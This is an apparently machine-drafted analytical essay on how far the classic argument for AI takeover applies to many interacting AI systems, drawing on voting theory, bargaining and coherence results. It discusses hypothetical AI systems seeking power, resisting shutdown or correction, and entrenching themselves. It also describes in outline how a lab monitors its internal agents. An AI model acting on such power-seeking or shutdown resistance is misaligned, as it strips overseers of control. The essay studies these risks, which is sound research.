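# Which premises of the classic AI risk argument hold when optimization is spread over many AI systems

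## The classic argument and three kinds of distributed optimization

According to the classic argument for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goal would take power from humanity, and people would get no second chance to fix the mistake. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the argument, and most of them wrote about a single machine with one goal. The machine plans, gathers resources, stops people from switching it off, and takes power.

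AI companies now run many AI systems, so the systems' combined effects matter. Distributed optimization is a process in which many systems together push the world towards some outcomes, whether or not any of them aims at those outcomes. It is an open question how much of the classic argument applies to this process. The answer may differ by premise, since some premises require a machine that plans, while others may only require many machines pushing towards the same outcomes.

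### Agents, optimizers and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is something that pursues objectives with the help of a model of the world. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants to be in New York and therefore books a flight, looks up the departure time and gets up early to pack.

"Optimizer" is the wider term, covering any process that searches through possibilities and selects ones that score well by some measure. A satnav that compares routes and displays the fastest is an optimizer, even though it doesn't drive the car. The search can also be spread over many individuals. When hundreds of people walk across the corner of a lawn, they wear a track close to the shortest route, though none of them meant to make a path.

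A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action *a* adds up those numbers over all outcomes *o*, weighting each by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the traveller assigns a utility of 10 to catching the flight after taking a cheap train, 7 to catching it after taking an expensive taxi, and 0 to missing it. The train arrives in time with probability 0.6 and the taxi with probability 0.95. The train has an expected utility of 6 and the taxi 6.65, so the taxi is the better choice. A planner is a single decision-maker that compares whole courses of action by their results, as the traveller does here, and picks one.

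An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough that an observer could describe it as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) illustrates the harm of incoherence with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep driving in a circle, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Anyone who notices the pattern can also make money from it.

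### The classic argument, premise by premise

Written out, with the conclusion as its last line, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and will pursue them coherently.
2. Those goals may be almost anything, however intelligent the system is (orthogonality).
3. Most goals give a system reason to seek power and to avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
4. One system can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to disempower all opponents if it tries.
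5. That system will resist people's attempts to change it, replace it or switch it off.
6. So the first critical try must succeed. This is the first occasion on which people could not survive a failure of alignment (of getting the system to pursue what they intend), and so could not learn from it.

The premise about coherence goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives" in advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One drive is to turn vague goals into an explicit utility function. Omohundro explains in the talk that, by a theorem from economics, an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility is open to losing resources for nothing. Competitors in markets and in evolution punish only the flaws they are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system that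 inspects its own design has reason to remove every flaw it has the resources to remove. This stronger pressure requires something that can examine and rewrite itself as a whole, and Omohundro nearly always speaks of "a system". He makes one passing remark about collectives, that irrationality in the whole often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational.

Some writers in this tradition think the pressure towards coherence is weaker. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and that it saves some thinking.

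Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible. He takes intelligence to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational mind, a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis leaves open how hard a given pairing is to build, so it alone gives no probability that an AI system's goals will be bad. It is also a claim about individuals, since Bostrom pictures a graph on which each point stands for one possible agent.

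Omohundro and Bostrom both contributed to the idea of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's example is a robot that values only playing chess. It has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games, and also to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. Bostrom argues more generally that, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent does better if it survives, keeps its present goals, gets smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources. His most dramatic case, in which the agent expands through space without limit, concerns a singleton, meaning an agent that has no significant rivals and can set policy for the whole world on its own. He is much more cautious about an agent among others of similar power. Such an agent may find expansion not worthwhile, and strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that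 we do not currently fully comprehend". Much of the uncertainty about distributed optimization concerns these complications.

The single agent in these texts may have many bodies, though. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes systems that guard against destruction by making copies of themselves or proxy agents and spreading them out, so that losing one matters less. Each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom suggests that for software agents that can duplicate themselves and swap memories, it may make more sense to count agents by their final goals than by their bodies. Counted that way, a thousand copies with one goal are nearly one agent, and the classic argument applies to them with little change as long as they keep the same goal.

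Decisive strategic advantage is also Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The 2012 paper already describes the idea as a special case, in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals becomes the first superintelligence and so might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future as it prefers. This case depends heavily on there being a single such agent, because the advantage comes from being first and having no equal.

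Resistance to correction follows from what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. If people rewrite an agent's goals, it will stop working for its present ones, so it has a reason to prevent the rewriting. Nate Soares and colleagues use the name corrigibility for the problem of building a system that does not obstruct its makers when they correct it. They too mostly reason about one system and its programmers. "Resistance to correction" can also mean anything that makes it hard for people to change, replace or switch off an AI system, whether or not the system intends it, but the classic premise concerns only intended resistance.

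The last step is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people will not have a hundred years and unlimited retries to solve alignment, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would leave nobody to try again. He does not claim that they would fail under those conditions, which are roughly how science normally proceeds. This step depends on all the earlier ones. If no single system can win outright, it is much less clear which try is the critical one.

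### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith's report restates the worry in a form that depends much less on one machine. He writes about "APS" systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using models of the world. And they have strategic awareness: those models represent, fairly accurately, what gaining and keeping power over people would bring about. His six steps, all to happen by 2070, are these:

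1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
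5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of six conditional probabilities. Halving any one of them while keeping the others fixed halves the total. Carlsmith put that total at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022, and called his estimate highly unstable.

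In Carlsmith's version, the damage and the loss of power are collective, so many systems may each take a little power. Carlsmith also avoids relying on utility maximization, and he says he is less focused than some other writers on one actor coming to dominate the world. His argument therefore doesn't require a single dominant system or strict coherence, but it does require planning, because every APS system plans by definition.

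Carlsmith keeps power-seeking in the argument because, without it, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time. AI systems that do not seek power could do a great deal of harm, he allows, but they would not try to keep what power they had once people moved to stop them. Nuclear contamination, similarly, is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it is not trying to spread. Anyone who thinks humanity could lose control to systems that never seek it needs to explain why people would not notice and contain them. In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions intermediate cases such as pathogens and computer viruses, which replicate well but lack the relevant intelligence. A mass of competing AI systems might resemble those, except that each system would be intelligent.

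### Directed teams, bargaining coalitions and competitive populations

"Many AI systems" can mean very different things, depending mostly on whether the systems share a goal and whether anyone plans for all of them.

In a directed team, many AI systems work toward one shared goal on tasks assigned to them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that writes a financial report. An orchestrating agent sends a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, analyses the trend. The orchestrator then assembles the summary. No member could have produced the report alone, but the orchestrator is a planner in the ordinary sense. The same authors argue that teams like this may hold together better than human organizations do, because the members can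 communicate at very high bandwidth, may be copies of one underlying model, and can all deal with the orchestrator directly.

A bargaining coalition consists of AI systems with different goals that agree on a joint course of action. For example, purchasing agents at two manufacturers, one set up to get low prices and the other to get fast delivery, might agree to place a single large order for chips and split the discount. Each agent keeps its original goal. People enforce such deals with contracts and courts. Bostrom describes a stranger method, in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets the others verify that it has done so. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, mentions a harsher variant, in which an agent changes its utility function to value retaliation even when retaliating sets back its other goals, then shows the change to its opponents to deter them. Both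 methods rest on the strong assumption that agents can reliably inspect one another's goals.

A competitive population consists of AI systems with no joint plan, whose numbers and influence depend on how well each does against the others. Individual systems may still plan quite well for themselves. For example, rival vendors might sell customer-service agents to shops, which renew the agents that close the most complaints per dollar and drop the rest. After several rounds, the agents still in use might all be good at talking customers out of refunds, although no vendor designed them to do this and no shop asked for it. This process is selection, in which a population changes because some variants are kept or copied more than others.

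Real systems mix all three kinds. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents both to form groups, such as fully automated firms, and to trade with other agents in markets. Such a firm would be a directed team on the inside and a member of a competitive population on the outside, and it might also belong to a coalition with two of its suppliers. The labels therefore describe relations between systems at a given scale. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when a member stops doing its part. An orchestrator reassigns the task, coalition partners renegotiate, and competitors take over the customers.

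### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that a single, very capable machine is sure to arrive first, which makes all this more important. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single entity, and can then test and correct it before release. In their December 2025 paper, they instead propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which holds that general capability may first appear across a group of agents, none of which is general by itself.

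The mechanism is division of labour. Agents pass each task to whichever has the best skill or tool for it, and break up tasks that none can do alone. The economic case is that the most advanced model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialists and for software that routes work between them. Shared communication protocols make it easy to add new specialists. An earlier form of the idea is Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of bounded services.

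If this is right, there may be no clear moment of arrival. Skills could accumulate slowly across the network, or someone could introduce a better orchestrator and suddenly raise the whole network's ability. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would recognize the change immediately. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks in many fields that no single member could solve, and for stable, heavily connected clusters within the network.

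The claim that general intelligence will appear first in a patchwork of systems remains a hypothesis. The financial report example shows that a team can outperform its members at one kind of job, which is far from generality, and the paper says that the network will stay sparse if agents remain costly to deploy. A single model could also become general before any patchwork does. Many instances of that model would then presumably interact, and the paper allows that interacting systems at that level may need the same kind of governance.

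According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000", from the same company post.) This count does not establish that the agents cooperate, and if most of them are instances of Anthropic's own model, Claude, they look more like Omohundro's copies than like a patchwork of specialists.

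Anthropic's figures give some idea of the work involved in monitoring so many agents. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system scans transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Mint reports that the company designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a check on individual actions could easily miss.

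### Three candidate verdicts

One possible view is that the classic argument about takeover, in which AI systems deliberately seize control, also applies to groups of AI systems. A directed team already has a central planner, so the classic premises may fit it about as well as they fit a lone machine. They might also fit a coalition if its members can agree on a plan and keep to it. On this view, the argument used a lone machine because it was easier to explain, and Carlsmith's wording ("in aggregate") shows how little the argument has to change to cover groups.

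Another is that the argument turns into a different one with a similar conclusion. In structural erosion, humans lose influence as AI replaces their work and judgment in many separate steps, without any seizure of power. A well-known example is the "production web", a scenario in which automated companies increasingly serve one another. The obstacle to removing AI systems here is entrenchment, which means that a system gets harder to remove over time as other things come to depend on it. A hospital that has run its scheduling on an AI system for ten years may be unable to switch it off, even if the system never resisted. If that can happen across a whole economy, it answers Carlsmith's doubt about how people could fail to contain systems that do not seek power.

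The argument may also get weaker. Its middle premises describe what a planner has reason to do, and if nothing compares plans for the whole group of systems, it is unclear what would have those reasons. Separate systems with separate goals may get in each other's way. They may also fail often and on a small scale, which would give people the retries that Yudkowsky thinks they will lack. Anyone who defends this conclusion has to show that the systems stay separate, since they can form teams and learn to bargain.

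More than one of these could be true, for different groups or at different times. For example, competing systems might wear down human influence over many years without any of them seeking power, and leave an economy in which a later coalition that did seek power would meet very little resistance.

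## Coherence: whether a group of AI systems has consistent preferences

The classic argument starts from an AI system that has goals and pursues them coherently, and the argument's later premises depend on this. A system with consistent preferences can work out which resources would serve them, and the theorems on power-seeking mostly assume such a system. If a group of AI systems has no consistent preferences, it is unclear what the group would seek power for.

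A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter ranks the three options consistently. Other results, most of them from twentieth-century economics, give conditions under which a group behaves exactly like one consistent agent. Which results apply to a group of AI systems depends on how its members make decisions together.

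### The axioms and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of coherence in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
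- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent compares A with B, and then someone mixes the same chance of C into both, the comparison comes out the same way.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function, and any agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies them. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* treats independence as the controversial axiom and the other three as fairly safe.

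The theorem does not establish whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that they will relies on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts, but that together return it to where it started with less money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues more generally that an agent that violates the axioms will make patently bad choices in some multi-stage problems. One such agent is Omohundro's circling driver, who violates transitivity.

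The money pump argument is weaker than a proof that agents must have consistent preferences. It requires somebody to spot the inconsistency and offer the right trades in the right order, and the agent to accept each one without considering where the series leads. An agent that looks ahead can refuse the first trade, so money pumps mainly give short-sighted agents a reason to become coherent.

### Majorities that go in circles

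Suppose three AI agents run deliveries for an online shop and choose a carrier by majority vote. The price agent tries to keep costs down, the speed agent wants parcels to arrive quickly, and the reliability agent wants them to arrive at all. They rank three carriers like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agent | Atlas | Bolt | Crate |
| Speed agent | Bolt | Crate | Atlas |
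| Reliability agent | Crate | Atlas | Bolt |

Each agent's ranking is consistent. But the price and reliability agents prefer Atlas to Bolt, the price and speed agents prefer Bolt to Crate, and the speed and reliability agents prefer Crate to Atlas. So the group prefers Atlas to Bolt, Bolt to Crate, and Crate to Atlas, a violation of transitivity called a Condorcet cycle.

A broker can exploit it. Suppose the shop has a contract with Atlas. The broker offers to swap it for one with Crate for $100, a fee small enough that any agent would pay it to get a carrier it prefers. The speed and reliability agents vote yes. The broker then offers Bolt in place of Crate for another $100, and the price and speed agents vote yes. Finally, the broker offers Atlas in place of Bolt for another $100, and the price and reliability agents vote yes. The shop is back with Atlas and has lost $300, even though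 each agent won two of the three votes and each of its votes, taken alone, was correct by its own standards.

The agents could limit the broker to charging for two swaps at most by never returning to a carrier they have voted out. But under this rule, the order of the votes determines the winner. If the first vote is Atlas against Bolt, Atlas wins it and then loses to Crate. If the first vote is Bolt against Crate, Atlas is the final winner, and if it is Crate against Atlas, Bolt is. In a team of AI agents, the software that schedules the votes would therefore determine the outcome, even if nobody intended it to.

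Cycles may not come up often. If the three agents ranked the carriers at random, 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18, would produce a cycle. The proportion rises with the number of options. Copies of one model probably wouldn't rank at random, though, and cycles are usually rarer among voters with similar rankings.

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule solves the problem in general. When a group of two or more members ranks three or more options, no method of turning the members' rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

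- It works for every combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If every member ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on where they put any other option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences become the group's whatever everyone else prefers.

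Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of coherence for every possible mix of members, but a particular group can still be coherent. A group can also secure coherence by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. An orchestrating agent that decides everything is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, and its team is coherent because the team's ranking is the orchestrator's. A group could also admit only members whose rankings fit together, or have members report how strongly they prefer each option, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

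### Consistent members, inconsistent judgments

An expected-utility maximizer needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences, and majority voting can fail to produce consistent beliefs too. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analysed this failure, called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three AI reviewers must decide whether to release a software update. They all accept that the team should release it if and only if the code is secure and the client has consented.

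| | Is the code secure? | Has the client consented? | Should the team release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but by majority vote the team holds that the code is secure, that the client has consented, and that the team should not release the update. Together, these judgments contradict the rule that everybody accepted. List and Pettit proved that, on linked questions like these, no procedure that counts all members equally and handles all questions in the same way gives complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of consistent individual judgments.

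The team can restore consistency by voting only on the two premises and deducing the conclusion. It then releases the update, even though two of its three reviewers think it shouldn't. A person overseeing the team who asked each reviewer for its opinion might wrongly conclude that the update was on hold. The team could instead vote on the release alone and decide against it, but each available reason for that decision would then be rejected by a majority of the reviewers.

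### Harsanyi's theorem

The results so far are about what can go wrong. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi approached the question from the other side, by asking what a coherent group would have to look like. Suppose that each member maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group respects unanimity, so that it never goes against a preference all its members share. Then the group's utility for an outcome *o* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

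U(*o*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*o*)

Economists call respect for unanimity the Pareto principle, and the economics paper *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the theorem as an application of that principle to risky choices. The theorem does not fix the weights, which determine how much each member counts.

Harsanyi assumed that the group maximizes expected utility, so his theorem is no evidence that real groups do. But it shows that a group can be coherent and respect its members' preferences only if it assigns weights to their utilities and maximizes the weighted sum.

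Some groups have a good reason not to maximize Harsanyi's weighted sum of their members' utilities. Suppose a forecasting system and a translation system share a computer that only one of them can use tonight. Using it is worth 1 to either system, and going without is worth 0. If one system gets the computer, the weighted sum equals that system's weight. A coin flip gives each system an expected utility of 0.5, so the sum is the average of the two weights. The group is therefore indifferent between all three options if the weights are equal, and otherwise prefers to give the computer to the system with the larger weight. No choice of weights makes it strictly prefer the coin flip, even though a flip seems fairer than handing the computer to one system. The economist Peter Diamond made essentially this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

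Suppose the group instead multiplies the expected utilities. Giving the computer to the forecaster scores 1 × 0 = 0, and giving it to the translator scores 0 × 1 = 0. The coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the group prefers it to both.

That preference violates the independence axiom. The group is indifferent between the forecaster having the computer and the translator having it. If each option is mixed with a 50% chance that the translator gets it, the forecaster's option becomes the coin flip and the translator's option doesn't change. By independence the group should still be indifferent, but it scores the coin flip at 0.25 and the translator's option at 0. A group that cares about fairness in this way is therefore incoherent by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard.

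### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant thinks this is a problem with the axiom, not with the group. In what he calls geometric rationality, an agent made up of several parties maximizes the geometric average of their expected utilities. For two parties with equal weight, this ranks options the same way as their product does. This is close to John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of each side's gain over having no deal.

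Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either. The following utilities are made up, but they fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston, since 2 × 3 = 6 beats 4 × 1 = 4. But there is an 80% chance that they move to California for the job, so they need a fallback for the other 20%. If the fallback is Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of 19.68. If it is Boston, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2, so they choose Atlanta. Bob does so well if they move to California that it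 is fair for Alice to get her preferred fallback. This violates independence, which requires that the chance of California not affect how they compare Atlanta with Boston.

This seems to leave the couple open to a money pump. Once the job has fallen through, an outsider could offer to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they reconsider at that point, they will pay to undo their own plan. Garrabrant answers that they won't reconsider, because they agreed on a policy before they knew how things would turn out and they stick to it, so the outsider earns nothing. This defence works only if Bob keeps a promise that no longer benefits him.

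### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, draws on Garrabrant's argument in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. One of these is a general goal of making the whole set of goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate. Ngo is mainly describing what may happen inside one mind, but he thinks companies and countries can be coalitional in the same way. He mentions the United States as a coalition of states that has balanced their rights against central power since it formed.

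On this picture, a weak member can keep considerable influence over much cleverer ones if it secured a deal early on. In the classic picture, by contrast, one goal ends up controlling everything. Ngo has since suggested that members would bargain mostly over procedures, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. They might agree that one divides a resource and another picks a share, or that each takes charge of one type of decision. There may be no single set of beliefs and goals that explains all the resulting decisions.

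One commenter on Ngo's proposal replied that ideal bargainers would still merge into a single maximizer. Each pair of expected utilities that two AI systems could achieve together can be plotted as a point. Good bargainers won't settle for a deal if another is better for both, so they will end up on the outer edge of the plotted region. Because they can use lotteries, the region is convex, and every point on that edge maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. The systems can therefore pick a point on the edge, find the weights, and build one successor that maximizes that sum.

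Fairness may not prevent this. Suppose the forecaster and the translator could split the computer's time, and each got a utility equal to the square root of its share. An equal split would give each about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, against a total of 1 if either took everything. Maximizing an ordinary sum with equal weights would therefore already lead them to share. The systems would need to flip a coin only where the edge is a straight line, as in the all-or-nothing case, and they could do so once, at the start, to decide which maximizer to become.

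Ngo accepts the reasoning for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails quickly when conditions are less than ideal. Each system has an incentive to lie about what it wants, and whoever loses the coin flip has an incentive to break the deal. Outsiders may also be able to manipulate the merged system, for example by making one party's preferred outcome artificially easy to achieve. So the disagreement depends largely on whether deals can be enforced. AI systems that could inspect one another reliably and hand over all their resources to a successor would come close to the ideal, and could well merge. It is less clear why systems would keep ordinary deals. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its predecessors' commitments can hardly expect its successors to keep its own.

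### Committees with vetoes

Groups can be incoherent in a milder way, by having no preference between some options. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member always wants pepperoni, and another always wants mushrooms. Whichever of the two pizzas the committee has, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap for the other, so the committee keeps it. The committee is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent buyer would swap either way for free.

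A committee of utility maximizers who each hold a veto violates completeness, so no utility function describes its choices. Nobody can run a money pump on it, though, because it only accepts trades that leave no member worse off, and a series of those can't bring it back to where it started with less money. Wentworth shows that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options are equivalent to those of some such committee. His main real example is a market. What a market does depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and the traders will never agree to redistribute it for its own sake, so the market has no preference between distributions. Two markets with the same prices today can therefore behave differently tomorrow if their histories left wealth spread differently.

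Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares argued that a committee of this sort throws away gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author, David, imagine sharing pizzas that they value as follows:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few random chances to swap their current pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a result, they sometimes end up with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

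They can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. If one of these moves is likely to come up more often than the other, the contract might favour one of them, so they let a random draw decide whether each veto lapses. They set the odds so that anchovy remains as likely as before. Suppose the contract moves a net ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. David then gains 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 in expected utility, and John gains 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1. If both vetoes lapse, the pair have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. In general, committees that are free to make such contracts have a reason to keep making them until they behave like a single utility maximizer.

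Wentworth and his co-author list several gaps in the argument. The members have to agree on how likely the various offers are. In the simple version, they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A dispute over how to split the gains might stop them from signing. The contracts also have to be binding, as the merger argument required.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* considers two standards of coherence for a group. The weak standard is that nobody can pump money out of the group, and the strong one is that the group never passes up a guaranteed gain. The speaker who represents Wentworth's earlier view thinks many real systems meet the weak standard but far fewer meet the strong one. The other speaker expects a market of competent enough participants to meet both. AI traders might be more competent than human ones and able to write contracts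 more cheaply, so the strong standard could fit their markets better than it fits today's.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem in economics shows that even if every trader in a market maximizes utility, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any continuous way that balances their budgets and depends only on relative prices. The market's demand therefore need not resemble that of any single maximizer.

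### When groups become coherent

The simplest way for a group to have consistent preferences is for its members to share a goal. If they have the same utility function and the same information, they rank the options identically, and by unanimity the group has that ranking too. Members with the same utility function but different information can still run into the discursive dilemma if they vote without pooling what they know.

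A group can also act coherently towards a goal that none of its members has. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training AI systems, one component, the critic, learns to predict rewards, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither aims at the reward itself, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves for a one-step case that the two together behave as a single agent that maximizes reward.

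A group whose members have different goals may still have consistent preferences if the members' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three AI agents vote on how many servers to rent, and their ideal numbers are 10, 20 and 40. Twenty beats any smaller number because the agents that want 20 and 40 vote for it, and it beats any larger number because the agents that want 10 and 20 vote for it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences never produces a cycle. The three delivery agents' preferences were not single-peaked, because single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle one last, and Atlas, Bolt and Crate were each some agent's last choice.

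Jørgensen and colleagues tested how much the voting procedure matters. They define a group as a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value, because any system maximizes such a function and it predicts nothing. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, and had each country vote on how much to pollute. They then changed how much individual citizens benefit from pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as one utility maximizer. They compared this model with a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

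Under median voting, which adopts the middle citizen's preferred level, the model's average error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline. Its error was 0.062, against 1.254, under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which citizens pay for the costs their votes impose on others and so have a reason to vote honestly. Under the third procedure, in which a randomly chosen citizen decides, the model's error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. Letting one member decide makes a group coherent, but perhaps only if the same member stays in charge.

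The simulation is a proof of concept, and its citizens are equations, not AI systems. It was also a fairly easy test of coherence, because every citizen's utility function has the same simple shape and the model gives the countries utility functions of that shape too. The result for random dictators may be bad partly because such noisy outcomes made the predictor hard to train.

### An experiment with language models

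A shared goal does not ensure that a group will act as a unit. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of ten AI agents on a guessing game, with every agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. It is therefore a bad idea for them all to reason alike. If ten agents hear "too high" and all lower their guesses by the same amount, the total drops by ten times that amount and may well end up too low. The next correction can then send it too high again.

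Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain groups got only the rules. In the persona groups, each agent also received an invented character with a job, a personality and values. The remaining groups got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

That instruction changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the size of the whole group's next error. In the plain and persona groups, the guesses had essentially no predictive value once he corrected for trends over time. In the groups whose agents also thought about one another, the guesses did help predict the error. Those agents also settled into more distinct roles, differing consistently in how high they guessed or how quickly they adjusted.

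Even so, the groups told to think about one another did not win significantly more often. Riedl found that groups did better when their agents were both aligned and complementary, but neither quality alone predicted success. His more direct evidence that the instruction helped by making the agents more complementary fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). On one of his main measures of whether a group is more than its parts, only about 3.5% of individual games passed a test that 5% would pass by chance, so the evidence for that effect depends on pooling all the games. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting.

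The experiment measured coordination on a goal that Riedl set, so it can't show whether a group has consistent preferences of its own, but it is relevant to how shared goals lead to joint action. Ten copies of one model with the same goal were rather disorganized by default, and a short instruction made them more predictable as a group. The models are old by current standards and couldn't talk to each other, so newer agents with a shared chat channel would probably coordinate far more easily.

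### Teams, coalitions and populations

The coherence premise largely holds for directed teams. An orchestrator with consistent preferences can give the whole team consistent preferences, and copies of one model with a shared goal have no conflicting interests that a vote could turn into cyclic preferences. The main exceptions are that the team may coordinate badly, as Riedl's plain groups did, or may combine its members' separate judgments into a set that contradicts itself. Both problems look fixable, and a developer who wants a useful product will try to fix them.

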